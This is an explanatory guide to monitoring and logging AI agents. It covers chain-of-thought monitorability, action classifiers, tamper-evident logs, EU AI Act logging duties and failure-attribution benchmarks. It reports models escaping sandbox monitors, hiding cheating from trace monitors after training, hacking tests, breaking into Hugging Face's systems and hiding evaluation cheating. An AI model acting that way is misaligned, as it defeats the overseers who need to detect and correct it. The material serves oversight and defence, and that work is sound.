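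The most recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release. AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. The main figures are in a Chinese news article about the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

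Researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take the same student an estimated 6 minutes at most.

The researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models hide anything in ordinary use.

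Monitors that read only actions are also becoming less effective. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting such a monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. However, the model refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. A model that must reason at length to carry out a complicated scheme will probably leave signs of it in the trace. In the shop's case, deciding to delete a table takes hardly any reasoning, so the model's need to write out its reasoning doesn't offer much protection. Even long reasoning doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) indicates.

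The measurements may also make the models look better than they are. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

### Training can hide reasoning or reveal it

The best-known warning about training came from OpenAI in March 2025. The company gave a reasoning model partly written software and told it to make all the tests pass. The model sometimes cheated by interfering with the tests, and it often described the plan openly in its trace, with phrases such as "Let's hack". GPT-4o, an older model acting as the monitor, caught far more of the cheating when it read the trace as well as the actions.

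The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The model cheated less, but the monitor caught almost none of the remaining cheating because the model had learned to keep its intentions out of the trace.

The monitor in this second experiment read only the trace, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model could hide its cheating this way only because the monitor could not see its actions. The experiment therefore shows that training against a reasoning monitor can ruin the trace as evidence, but not that the cheating would have escaped a monitor that also read the code.

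OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on reasoning, but that advice is hard to follow. OpenAI later found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. Its checks showed no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out subtler effects. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other ways training can make reasoning harder to monitor. Because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, training that grades only the answer can change the reasoning too. The paper adds that a reward that doesn't match what the developers want can also reduce monitorability.

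Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H is uncertainty in bits. If a model is equally likely to approve or refuse a request, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Its reasoning carries 1 bit of information about the output if it makes the decision certain, and none if it fits both outcomes equally well. The training doesn't involve a monitor, so the model isn't rewarded for evading one. The method improved monitorability in all three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose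 reasoning had not been degraded.

In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a model to mark important points in its reasoning. Whenever the answer it would give changes, the model writes a marker followed by the new answer, then a second marker to show whether it will continue or stop. To create training examples, the researchers interrupted a model after each reasoning step and asked for its answer. They inserted each answer that differed from the previous one into the original reasoning, then trained the model on the result.

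A monitor can check a proposed action before the model commits to it. In one test, an agent had to collect objects on a grid while avoiding hazards such as water or lava, and it failed if it made too many violations. A monitor with fixed rules checked each proposed move and saved the latest safe one as a replacement in case the final choice was unsafe. It found a safe move in 80% of the traces that would have ended in an unsafe one, and the success rate rose from 46% to 96%.

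Those figures depend heavily on the setting. The researchers built the monitor's rules from training runs, and the rules were almost perfect for this small world, while monitors based on language models were poor at recognising unsafe moves. An agent working in a shop's database would have no complete list of unsafe actions to check against. The agents were also small models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Still, a tester can check a marked answer, unlike an explanation of motives, by stopping the model at that point and seeing what it does.

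### Reading activity inside the model

Another approach is to examine the model's activations instead of the trace. Activations are the large sets of numbers a model computes as it processes text and uses to produce its next word. They could contain information that doesn't appear in the model's written output.

In December 2025, Anthropic introduced Activation Oracles, language models trained by its researchers to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. Linear probes are a simpler tool that tests the activations for one property, and developers are beginning to run them in some products. Auditors are trying out more advanced tools, but these are still experimental and not yet ready for broad use where safety depends on them.

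An Activation Oracle's answer is text that a model writes, and it can be wrong. But it has an advantage over a reconstruction such as Watson's because it is based on the model's activations. The shop could not use any of these tools on a model it reaches through a provider's website or API, because the activations stay on the provider's servers. For now, most customers will have to rely on traces and actions.

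### Should a monitor read the reasoning?

OpenAI's experiments suggest that a monitor should see the agent's reasoning. Anthropic made the opposite decision for the classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code, its software agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results that the tools return.

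Anthropic worries that the agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. Tool results may also contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. When Anthropic put the agent's text and the tool results back into the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

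This evidence comes from only 52 cases, so each one accounts for about two percentage points. Anthropic also restored the agent's messages and the tool results together, so the comparison cannot isolate the harm done by the agent's account.

OpenAI and Anthropic can both be right because their monitors had different jobs. OpenAI's monitor was built to detect cheating, and a model that writes "Let's hack" in its reasoning provides evidence that may be very hard to find in thousands of lines of code. Anthropic's classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, and Anthropic tuned it mainly for overeager agents and honest mistakes. An honestly mistaken agent has no bad intention to reveal, and its trace contains a sincere argument for going ahead.

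For example, a careful monitor that read the shop agent's reasoning, "The name includes 'test', so every row must be test data", might notice the weak inference, but a less careful one might accept it as a reason to approve the deletion. A monitor that saw only the instruction and the command would only have to decide whether "clear out stale test customers" authorised deleting every row in this table. The instruction does not name the table, so the safe answer is no.

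The two companies also tested different text. OpenAI's monitors read private reasoning, which the company tries not to grade in training. The messages that Anthropic removes are written for the user, and training shapes them directly.

Leaving out the reasoning makes some problems harder to detect. Anthropic's classifier cannot tell whether an agent found a job's identifier in a query or invented it, because the query's result is missing. It also cannot detect a harmful purpose behind an action that looks ordinary. Reading the reasoning has risks too. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Anthropic describes action checks and reasoning monitors as complementary.

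The shop should therefore use both monitors. The first reads the instruction and the proposed action, and can block the action. The second reads the full record, including the reasoning, and can raise an alarm but cannot overrule the first monitor's block. Persuasive reasoning then cannot get a dangerous command approved, but if the reasoning reveals a problem, the second monitor's alarm can still stop a command that looks harmless. This will also produce more false alarms.

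### Working rules

The engineer should check every important claim in a reasoning trace against logged events. If the agent writes that it has read the documentation, the record should contain an action that opened it. If the agent writes that a table holds only test data, the database's log should show no customer traffic. An unsupported claim may be an honest mistake, but it is a good reason to put a deletion on hold.

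**The shop should not use the monitor's flags to train an agent**, even if it never builds a model itself. If it fine-tunes an agent only on past runs that the monitor passed, it selects for reasoning that the monitor does not flag, whether or not the behaviour is safe. Repeatedly rewriting the agent's prompt until the alarms stop carries a similar risk. The shop should use alarms to find faults in its tools, permissions and instructions, and judge any retrained agent by what it does.

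**Each new model needs a new measurement.** A score for last year's model is weak evidence about its successor, as GPT-6 Astra showed. OpenAI has released many of its test datasets and reference code, so others can run the tests. The shop also needs a test based on its own work, for example 50 runs with a known fault and 50 without.

Suppose a monitor reading only actions catches 30 of the 50 faults and passes 45 of the 50 sound runs. Its score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. With the reasoning added, it catches 40 and passes 45, for a score of 0.72. If the score with reasoning falls to 0.54 under a new model while the actions-only score stays the same, the reasoning no longer adds anything measurable, and the shop should tighten its limits on actions before switching to that model. A change of one or two cases could easily be due to chance.

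The shop should repeat the test when it changes how long the model reasons or when the provider starts returning summaries instead of full traces, since either change can alter the text available to the monitor. If the score falls, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) offers a way to look for the cause. It treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm, and recommends starting with the earliest one that has failed. For example, a stronger monitor will not help if the revealing text never reached the log.

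## Keeping the record complete, intact and lawful

The engineer could explain the held deletion because the record contained every relevant entry and nobody had changed any of them. But entries go missing for ordinary technical reasons, and anyone who can write to a log may be able to rewrite it. The shop also can't keep everything forever, because the record soon fills up with customers' names and addresses.

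### How entries go missing

If a subagent's work passes through a queue or script that drops the main run's identifier, the log records the subagent's spans as a separate run with no parent. An engineer who opens the main run sees a message such as "Export complete" with none of the subagent's spans beneath it.

Size limits also cause gaps. Many logging systems cut off long fields. If `DELETE FROM customers WHERE created_by = 'staff'` is cut off after the table's name, it looks like an order to delete every customer. The harness also shortens the agent's context by replacing parts of it with summaries, so if the shop saves only the context from the end of a run, it loses the parts that were replaced.

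An engineer may also run an agent on a laptop, where the organization's server logging doesn't capture it. This is probably the worst gap in the record, because the whole run is missing.

Finally, logging can fail under load. The draft international standard on AI logging, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, would require developers to document what their system does when the log's memory is overloaded. The system can either stop the agent or let it continue unrecorded, as AgentTrace does. If an agent can delete things, the shop should stop it when its log is overloaded.

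Numbering the entries in each run makes some of these gaps visible, since a jump from 14 to 16 means an entry is missing. The shop should also log when something expected doesn't happen, such as when a subagent never replies. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard, counts an expected change that does not occur as an event.

### Sampling and the cost of storage

Teams that run websites often deliberately keep only a sample of their traces, because healthy page requests look much alike. Sampling works for estimating an average response time but badly for finding rare harm. The shop's agents take 40,000 actions a day, of which about 4 would do harm. If the shop kept 10% of its runs, it would record only one in ten harmful actions, or about one every two and a half days. If it sampled main agents and subagents separately at 10%, it would record both sides of only 1% of the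 hand-overs between them.

Waiting until runs end and keeping those with errors is better, but it would discard the run in which the scheduling agent cancelled an appointment too early, because every call in that run succeeded.

The usual reason for sampling is the cost of storing everything. Suppose each run has 40 steps, the model reads a 50,000-token context at each step, 2,000 of those tokens are new, and a token takes 4 bytes. Saving the whole context at every step takes 50,000 × 4 × 40 = 8,000,000 bytes per run.

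| | Full context at each step | New text only |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 8 MB | 0.32 MB |
| One day (1,000 runs) | 8 GB | 0.32 GB |
| Six months (183 days) | About 1,460 GB | About 59 GB |

The full contexts are mostly copies of the same text. Saving only the new text from every run takes less than half the space of a 10% sample of full contexts, which would need 0.8 GB a day. Backups and search indexes would add to all these figures, but 59 GB is small, and the shop has no good reason to sample.

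Forty steps of 2,000 tokens add 80,000 tokens, more than the context holds, so the harness must have summarised or dropped some text. To reconstruct what the model read at step 35, the shop needs the text of each summary and a record of when it took effect.

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 allows logging frequency to vary with risk, for example with more frequent logging during a cyberattack. If the shop has to log less, it should record only some of the harmless reads but still record every action that changes something.

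### Measuring coverage

Nobody can count missing entries by reading the record. The shop needs a separate list of what its agents did, and the database keeps one in its own log. Coverage is then a simple fraction:

coverage = agents' commands found in both logs ÷ all agents' commands in the database's log

To make this work, the shop gives its agents their own database accounts, which no person uses. Each night, a program matches entries in the two logs by the identifier sent with each command, then tries to match the remaining entries by time and wording.

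Suppose the database's log shows 12,000 commands from agents in a day, and 11,760 of them match. Overall coverage is 98%, but coverage of deletions is only 60%, because the 240 unmatched commands include 20 of the day's 50 deletions. The shop should therefore calculate coverage separately for each kind of action. Here the missing reads all come from one script that drops identifiers, and the missing deletions all come from one laptop.

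The number can also be misleading. If the engineer had run the laptop's agent with a personal password, the database would have attributed those 20 deletions to a person. The calculation would then have left them out, and coverage of deletions would have come out at 100%. To catch this, the shop should search personal accounts for commands that arrive faster than anyone could type them.

Entries in the record that have no match in the database's log also need an explanation. A held command should appear only in the record. Any other unmatched entry may mean a lost connection, a gap in the database's log, or an entry for an action that never happened.

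Reasoning doesn't change a database, so the closest check on whether it was all logged is the model provider's usage report. If the provider counted 41,000 calls and the record holds 40,000 `chat` spans, about 2.4% of the calls are missing. This comparison can't show whether the text of the recorded calls is complete.

### Stopping anyone from rewriting the record

If the record sits in a database the agent maintains, the agent could accidentally erase it during a clean-up. So the first protection is to deny the agent write access to stored entries. The agent's harness sends each entry to a separate program, the collector, and only the collector has the password to the store.

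The next protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted until a set date. The collector then can't alter old entries either, even if someone takes it over. An administrator of the storage system may still be able to switch this protection off, and a hash chain is a way to detect any tampering that follows.

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of text. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it. Real systems apply a function such as SHA-256 to the entry's full text. A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts at 500.

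| Entry | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| List tables | 3 tables | 7 × 500 + 3 = 3,503 | 503 |
| Export rows | 1,840 rows | 7 × 503 + 1,840 = 5,361 | 361 |
| Deletion held | 0 rows | 7 × 361 + 0 = 2,527 | 527 |

Suppose someone later changes 1,840 to 1,480. The export's fingerprint should now be 001, but the log still has 361. If the forger corrects that, the next fingerprint should be 007, but the log has 527. The forger has to recalculate every later fingerprint, and the chain then ends in 007. To catch this, the shop copies the latest fingerprint every hour to a system that the storage administrators don't control, where it is still 527.

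(The toy function is easy to fool. Changing 1,840 to 840 leaves the fingerprint at 361. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.)

**A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged.** If the export had never reached the log, the held deletion would have followed the list of tables, with a fingerprint of 7 × 503 + 0 = 3,521, shortened to its last three digits, 521. The chain 503, 521 would pass every check. It would also pass if an entry were false from the start, because the chain preserves whatever the collector received. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 describes integrity checking as ensuring that log data is accurate, complete and free of tampering, but a hash chain helps only with tampering. To find the missing export, the shop has to compare its record with the database's log, which would contain an export command that the shop's record lacks.

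### Protecting the people in the record

When the agent queries a customer table, the rows enter its context and then the log. After a few months, the log could be a second copy of the customer database, open to every engineer who debugs agents. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. Oversight is a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't justify storing everything.

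The shop can start by storing only what someone will use. To check that the export copied all 1,840 rows, an investigator needs only a row count and a fingerprint of the file.

For the rest, the collector can replace names and addresses with consistent stand-ins such as "customer 4127", so readers can still see when two actions concern the same person. Crude redaction destroys evidence. For example, if the agent picks out test accounts by the shop's own email domain, a filter that blanks every address also removes the best sign that the accounts belong to staff. It is better to hide only the part before the @. Stand-ins don't meet the drafts' definition of de-identification, which requires that nobody can identify the person, even indirectly. As long as the shop keeps the list linking stand-ins to customers, it should treat the log as personal data.

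Access to the logs should depend on a person's job. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 would require organisations to protect logged information according to the different purposes of its users, such as developers, testers and the people who monitor a live service. At the shop, engineers could read commands and timings with stand-ins in place. Someone investigating an incident could open the full text of the run involved after giving a reason, which the system would log. Auditors could have read-only access to every run.

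Deletion is harder to reconcile with a tamper-proof record, because the chain fails verification if the shop removes a customer's details from an old entry. One solution is to keep the personal text in a separate store and put only its fingerprint in the chain, so the shop can delete the text without invalidating the chain. The fingerprint should be computed from the text and a random number, and the shop should delete both. Otherwise someone could identify a deleted email address by hashing every customer's address until one matched. The shop's lawyers would need to judge whether the remaining fingerprint still counts as personal data.

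### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets minimum logging requirements only for high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's database agent is probably not high-risk. But if the shop used a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants, it would have changed the system's purpose, and under Article 25 the shop would count as the system's provider, with all of a provider's duties.

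The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers logs in three main places:

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help both its provider and its deployer (the organisation using it) monitor how it works.
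- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- **Article 26** gives deployers the same duty for the logs under their control.

Both retention rules apply unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data", so the GDPR still applies during the six months. A sensible reading is to keep the commands, times and decisions for the full period and to remove unneeded personal details earlier.

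Article 12 is vague about what logs must contain. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that matched, and the people who verified the result. For other systems it requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and it doesn't mention plans, reasoning or the arguments of tool calls. If an agent plans its own work, a log without these may not show why something went wrong, so a provider's argument that such a log is enough would be weak.

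Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control". If a model company never releases the raw reasoning, neither the agent's provider nor its deployer has it to keep. However, Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The provider can use that agreement to ask for reasoning traces. Authorities can demand access to a provider's logs with a reasoned request.

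None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the stand-alone systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amended rule gives no test for whether a new model counts as a significant change. The models behind agents change often, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

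### The two logging standards

According to the regulation, the delay is partly due to late standards, which are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into technical requirements. Two of them concern logging. Adam Leon Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical specification. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects that work to the AI Act. Once the process is complete, a provider that follows the European standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

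Under the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, developers would decide which events to log based on risk. They would have to justify those decisions in writing, along with the accuracy of their timestamps and any limits due to privacy or storage. The log must let a reader trace connections between events where managing a risk requires it. Triggers for an entry include software errors, signs of an attack, and human interventions.

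The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 requires logs to be traceable enough for the provider or an authority to verify that the system was working as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its provider must also keep logs until people can identify that harm and trace its cause. Six months might then be far too short, since a rejected job applicant, for instance, may not discover the reason for a year.

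However, its definition of harm is narrower than the shop's would be. Damage to property counts only if it can injure someone's health or interfere with fundamental rights. A shop that logged only what this standard requires might have little evidence of what happened after losing a table of orders.

Neither standard is ready to rely on. In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for public comment. *Artificial intelligence*, the page for ISO/IEC 24970 from the German standards body DIN, still lists that standard as a project. iTeh Standards gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date for prEN 18229-1. That standard could appear sooner, because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the bodies responsible for the European standards, have allowed AI Act standards to skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. They would then leave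 the comments for the next version.

A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has checked it against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. For the standard on quality management, this took about three months, from adoption on 12 July 2026 to listing on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At the same pace, a logging standard published on 30 May 2027 would gain legal effect around the start of September, three months before the duties begin. Providers who wait for it would have very little time to build anything, so they should work from the drafts and expect to make corrections.

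## Finding problems in the record

The shop's agents take 40,000 actions a day. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take 111 hours, a full day's work for 14 people, and nearly every action would be harmless. So software has to organise the record, pick out the runs that need attention and suggest where each one went wrong. Its suggestions are often mistaken, so a person has to check them before anyone acts on them.

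### Making entries comparable

Wang and colleagues' survey divides the handling of agents' logs into three stages: logging, structuring and mining. Structuring turns raw entries into an organised account of the run, and mining searches that account for problems. An agent's log is only partly organised to begin with, because the framework supplies fixed fields, such as the span type and the link to its parent, but the requests, retrieved documents and model messages are free text.

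Structuring starts with normalising, which means giving every event of the same kind the same fields. For example, the shop's agents can delete things with three different tools:

| Raw entry | Normalised as | What the action does |
|---|---|---|
| `run_sql: DELETE FROM carts WHERE age_days > 90` | delete | Erases rows permanently |
| `archive_customer(4127)` | delete | Hides an account, which staff can restore |
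| `rm /exports/customers_test.csv` | delete | Removes a file that may be the only backup |

With the shared label, an engineer can count a day's deletions in one search, but the count combines three different things. Wang and colleagues warn that "structural uniformity does not guarantee semantic equivalence", meaning that entries in the same format may mean different things. A rule that stopped an agent after ten deletions would apply equally to ten hidden accounts and ten erased tables. The shop should add a field showing whether staff can undo the action, and keep the raw entry beside the normalised one so that an engineer can check the label.

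The reasoning field can mislead in the same way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran an agent's task with several models and collected summaries of the models' reasoning. Depending on the model, 15–45% of the transcripts contained a refusal to continue. The researchers believe these refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. A program that searched the field for refusals would therefore count many that the agents never made.

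### Linking causes to effects

The span tree shows which operation started which, but not which operation used another's output. In the shop's run, the agent listed the tables in step 1 and wrote the delete command in step 3. The name `customers_test` passed from the step 1 result to the step 3 arguments, but the tree only shows the two operations under separate steps.

A program can add this link by finding the same name in both places, as AgentSight does with file names. An engineer can then work backwards from the deletion. The command depended on a table name, which came from a list of tables. No step supplied information about who used the table, so the engineer has found the missing check without reading the whole run.

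Text matching also creates false links, because a word such as "customers" appears in hundreds of the shop's entries. Some real links are hard to find because they span separate runs, for instance when one agent leaves a file that another opens two days later. An inferred link is a lead for the engineer to check, and the record should mark it as inferred.

### Summarising at several levels

Even a well-linked record is too long to read from start to finish. The shop's near-deletion could have four levels of detail:

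| Level | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Run | Asked to clear out stale test customers; copied one table; deletion held |
| Stage | Find: chose `customers_test` from three tables. Export: copied 1,840 rows. Delete: held |
| Step | One line each for the reasoning, the action and the result |
| Full text | Every message, argument and output |

An engineer reads the top level for every flagged run and goes deeper only where something looks odd. A diagnostic program can work the same way. In *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), a study of systems that diagnose failed runs, the model starts with only basic details, such as step numbers and agents' names, and must retrieve the full text of any step it examines.

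One level of grouping logged actions may not be enough. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, grouped into 6,280 clusters. Each cluster holds fewer than three actions on average, and 6,280 clusters are still too many for anyone to take in.

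These lines can omit the most important detail, just as a provider's summary of a reasoning trace can, so each should link to the spans it is based on. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

### Picking out the runs to read

A search can miss incidents if it leaves out part of the record. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked whether its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. An AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Staff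 noticed the omission only when they were gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

Anthropic then ran a much broader search in two stages. It first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

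A quick filter followed by a careful reader is a sensible design for the shop too, but the reader never sees the runs the filter rejects. The shop should start from a complete list of runs and have someone read a random sample of the rejected ones. If a sample of 300 contains no problems, the shop can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all rejected runs have one. With 980 rejected runs a day, the filter could still miss up to nine problem runs each day.

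### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic with its most powerful models, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor reads the whole conversation, including everything the agent saw, its tool calls and its reasoning. OpenAI sends the more severe cases for human review within 30 minutes.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported the results of the first five months, which covered tens of millions of runs. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare problems such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. The agents that misbehaved were mostly too eager to get around restrictions in order to finish a task, and OpenAI said it had seen no sign of goals beyond the task.

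If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most about one run in 20,000 raised a moderate alert. The missing 0.1% of traffic would then be about 20,000 runs, far more than the number of alerts. OpenAI said this traffic came mainly from bespoke or local setups. These are similar to the laptop in the shop's coverage calculation, and an unusual setup is a likely place for something to go wrong.

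Thirty minutes is quick for a human review but far too slow to prevent a deletion, since the shop's whole run took seven minutes. A monitor like this finds problems after they happen, though SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster one might eventually check actions before they run.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported on their own, along with others they had not. A critic objected that this was a low bar and asked how the company tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The objection is good because employees report what they notice. Suppose there are 100 problems, 20 of them conspicuous, and employees report 10 of the conspicuous ones. A monitor that caught only those 20 conspicuous problems would flag every reported problem but miss the other 80.

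The OpenAI researcher who had announced the figures replied that a model would have to come up with such an attack itself. The researcher expected the monitor to catch a model planning one, because the company's models seemed very easy to monitor and unable to control their reasoning. The researcher added that deliberately attacking the monitor was now a high priority.

The reply was reasonable in March but is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has proved harder to monitor than earlier models. It also doesn't cover failures in which the agent plans no evasion because it has wrongly concluded that its actions are fine. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged one of the break-ins, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

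Another critic asked why anyone should trust OpenAI's latest model to report on itself. The researcher answered that OpenAI checks each run several times with different monitors, including older models. This helps only if the monitors make different mistakes, which someone would have to measure.

The published figures cover only internal coding. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI made monitoring one of the four parts of its plan to prevent a repeat, alongside containment, alignment and incident response.

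### Checking a monitor against cases found by hand

AISI used a better method to test its own monitor, which looks for cheating in cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. A model reads each run's reasoning and actions, then labels the whole run and its individual actions.

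AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It then ran the monitor on cheating cases that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. The published account doesn't give the miss rate. As a hypothetical example, if the monitor caught 32 of 40 known cases, its miss rate would be 20%. If it then found 100 genuine cases in new runs, the best estimate of the true number would be 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125.

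This estimate is more informative than a match with employee reports, because AISI's reviewers were looking for cheating. It is still likely to be optimistic, since cheating too subtle for the reviewers never enters the set of known cases, and the estimate doesn't count the monitor's failures to catch it. AISI therefore treats its counts as lower bounds.

The monitor found attempts to cheat in every model that AISI tested. Asking the models was a poor substitute for monitoring, because they didn't reliably admit the attempts and described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 seldom wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules, because it decides how much to write before each action. A team that searched only the reasoning would usually have no text to search for that action.

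### Finding the step that caused a failure

After a monitor flags a run, the next task is to find where it went wrong, which researchers call failure attribution. A program receives the full log of a failed run and must identify the agent responsible and the decisive step, which *CoEvo-RSI* defines as the step at which the failure becomes unrecoverable.

Even a careful person may find this hard. If the shop's deletion had gone through, the decisive step by that definition would have been step 3, when the agent sent the command. But an engineer could also defend choosing step 2, by which point the agent had settled on the table, or the earlier gap in its plan.

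*TRAIL* (2025) is a widely used set of test cases in which each run can contain several errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes TRAIL's design. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 OpenTelemetry traces, nearly six per trace, and recorded each error's location, category, supporting evidence and level of impact. There are more than 20 categories, including planning mistakes, misuse of tools and violations of instructions. A program gets separate scores for finding the right span, naming the right category and doing both. Some of the traces come from a team of research agents, and the others, which are much longer, come from a single coding agent. Because a typical trace contains several errors, finding one does not establish why the run failed.

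Who&When, another set of test cases, has a single correct answer for each run. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, 126 by teams that an algorithm assembled and 58 by teams that people designed. According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step over several rounds of discussion. A program's step accuracy is the share of runs in which it names exactly that step.

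*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the original results. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives newer results from August 2026, obtained with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 without showing the program the correct answer to the task.

| Result | Step accuracy, teams assembled by an algorithm | Step accuracy, teams designed by people |
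|---|---|---|
| Original, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 reading step by step | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| Opus 5 with influence graphs | 55.2% | 29.3% |

The influence graphs, which represent how parts of the run affected one another, add 13 percentage points in the first group but only about 3 in the second. The second group has only 58 runs, so the true figure behind its 29.3% (17 runs) could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 42%. Naming the responsible agent is easier, with a success rate with the graphs of 71.2% in the first group and 63.8% in the second.

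Even these scores may overstate the programs' ability. *Structural Baselines Matter* points out that a program can sometimes guess the labelled step from its position in the run. If experts had labelled the first step in 30 of 100 runs, a program that always answered "step 1" would score 30% without reading anything. A program that scored 55% on the same runs would beat that guess by only 25 points. The paper therefore reports scores as a gain over such a guess.

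The scores are too harsh in other respects. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that in many of its wrong answers, GPT-5.1 had picked a later step in the same chain of events, such as the point where the agent checked or submitted its faulty result. An engineer who started there could follow the chain back to the cause. *DeFA* (2026) gives separate scores for answers within one step and within three steps of the labelled one, which is closer to what an engineer needs.

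A newer set, Who&When Pro, avoids disputes over the right label because its failures were created deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers inserted one error into each of a number of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. In October 2026, *CoEvo-RSI* left the single-agent runs out of its tests because programs already score close to the maximum on them.

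That is real progress, but the shop should rely on it cautiously. An error that someone inserts into a sound run has a clear starting point, but the shop's failure came from a vague request, a thin plan and a misleading name, and fixing any one of them might have prevented it.

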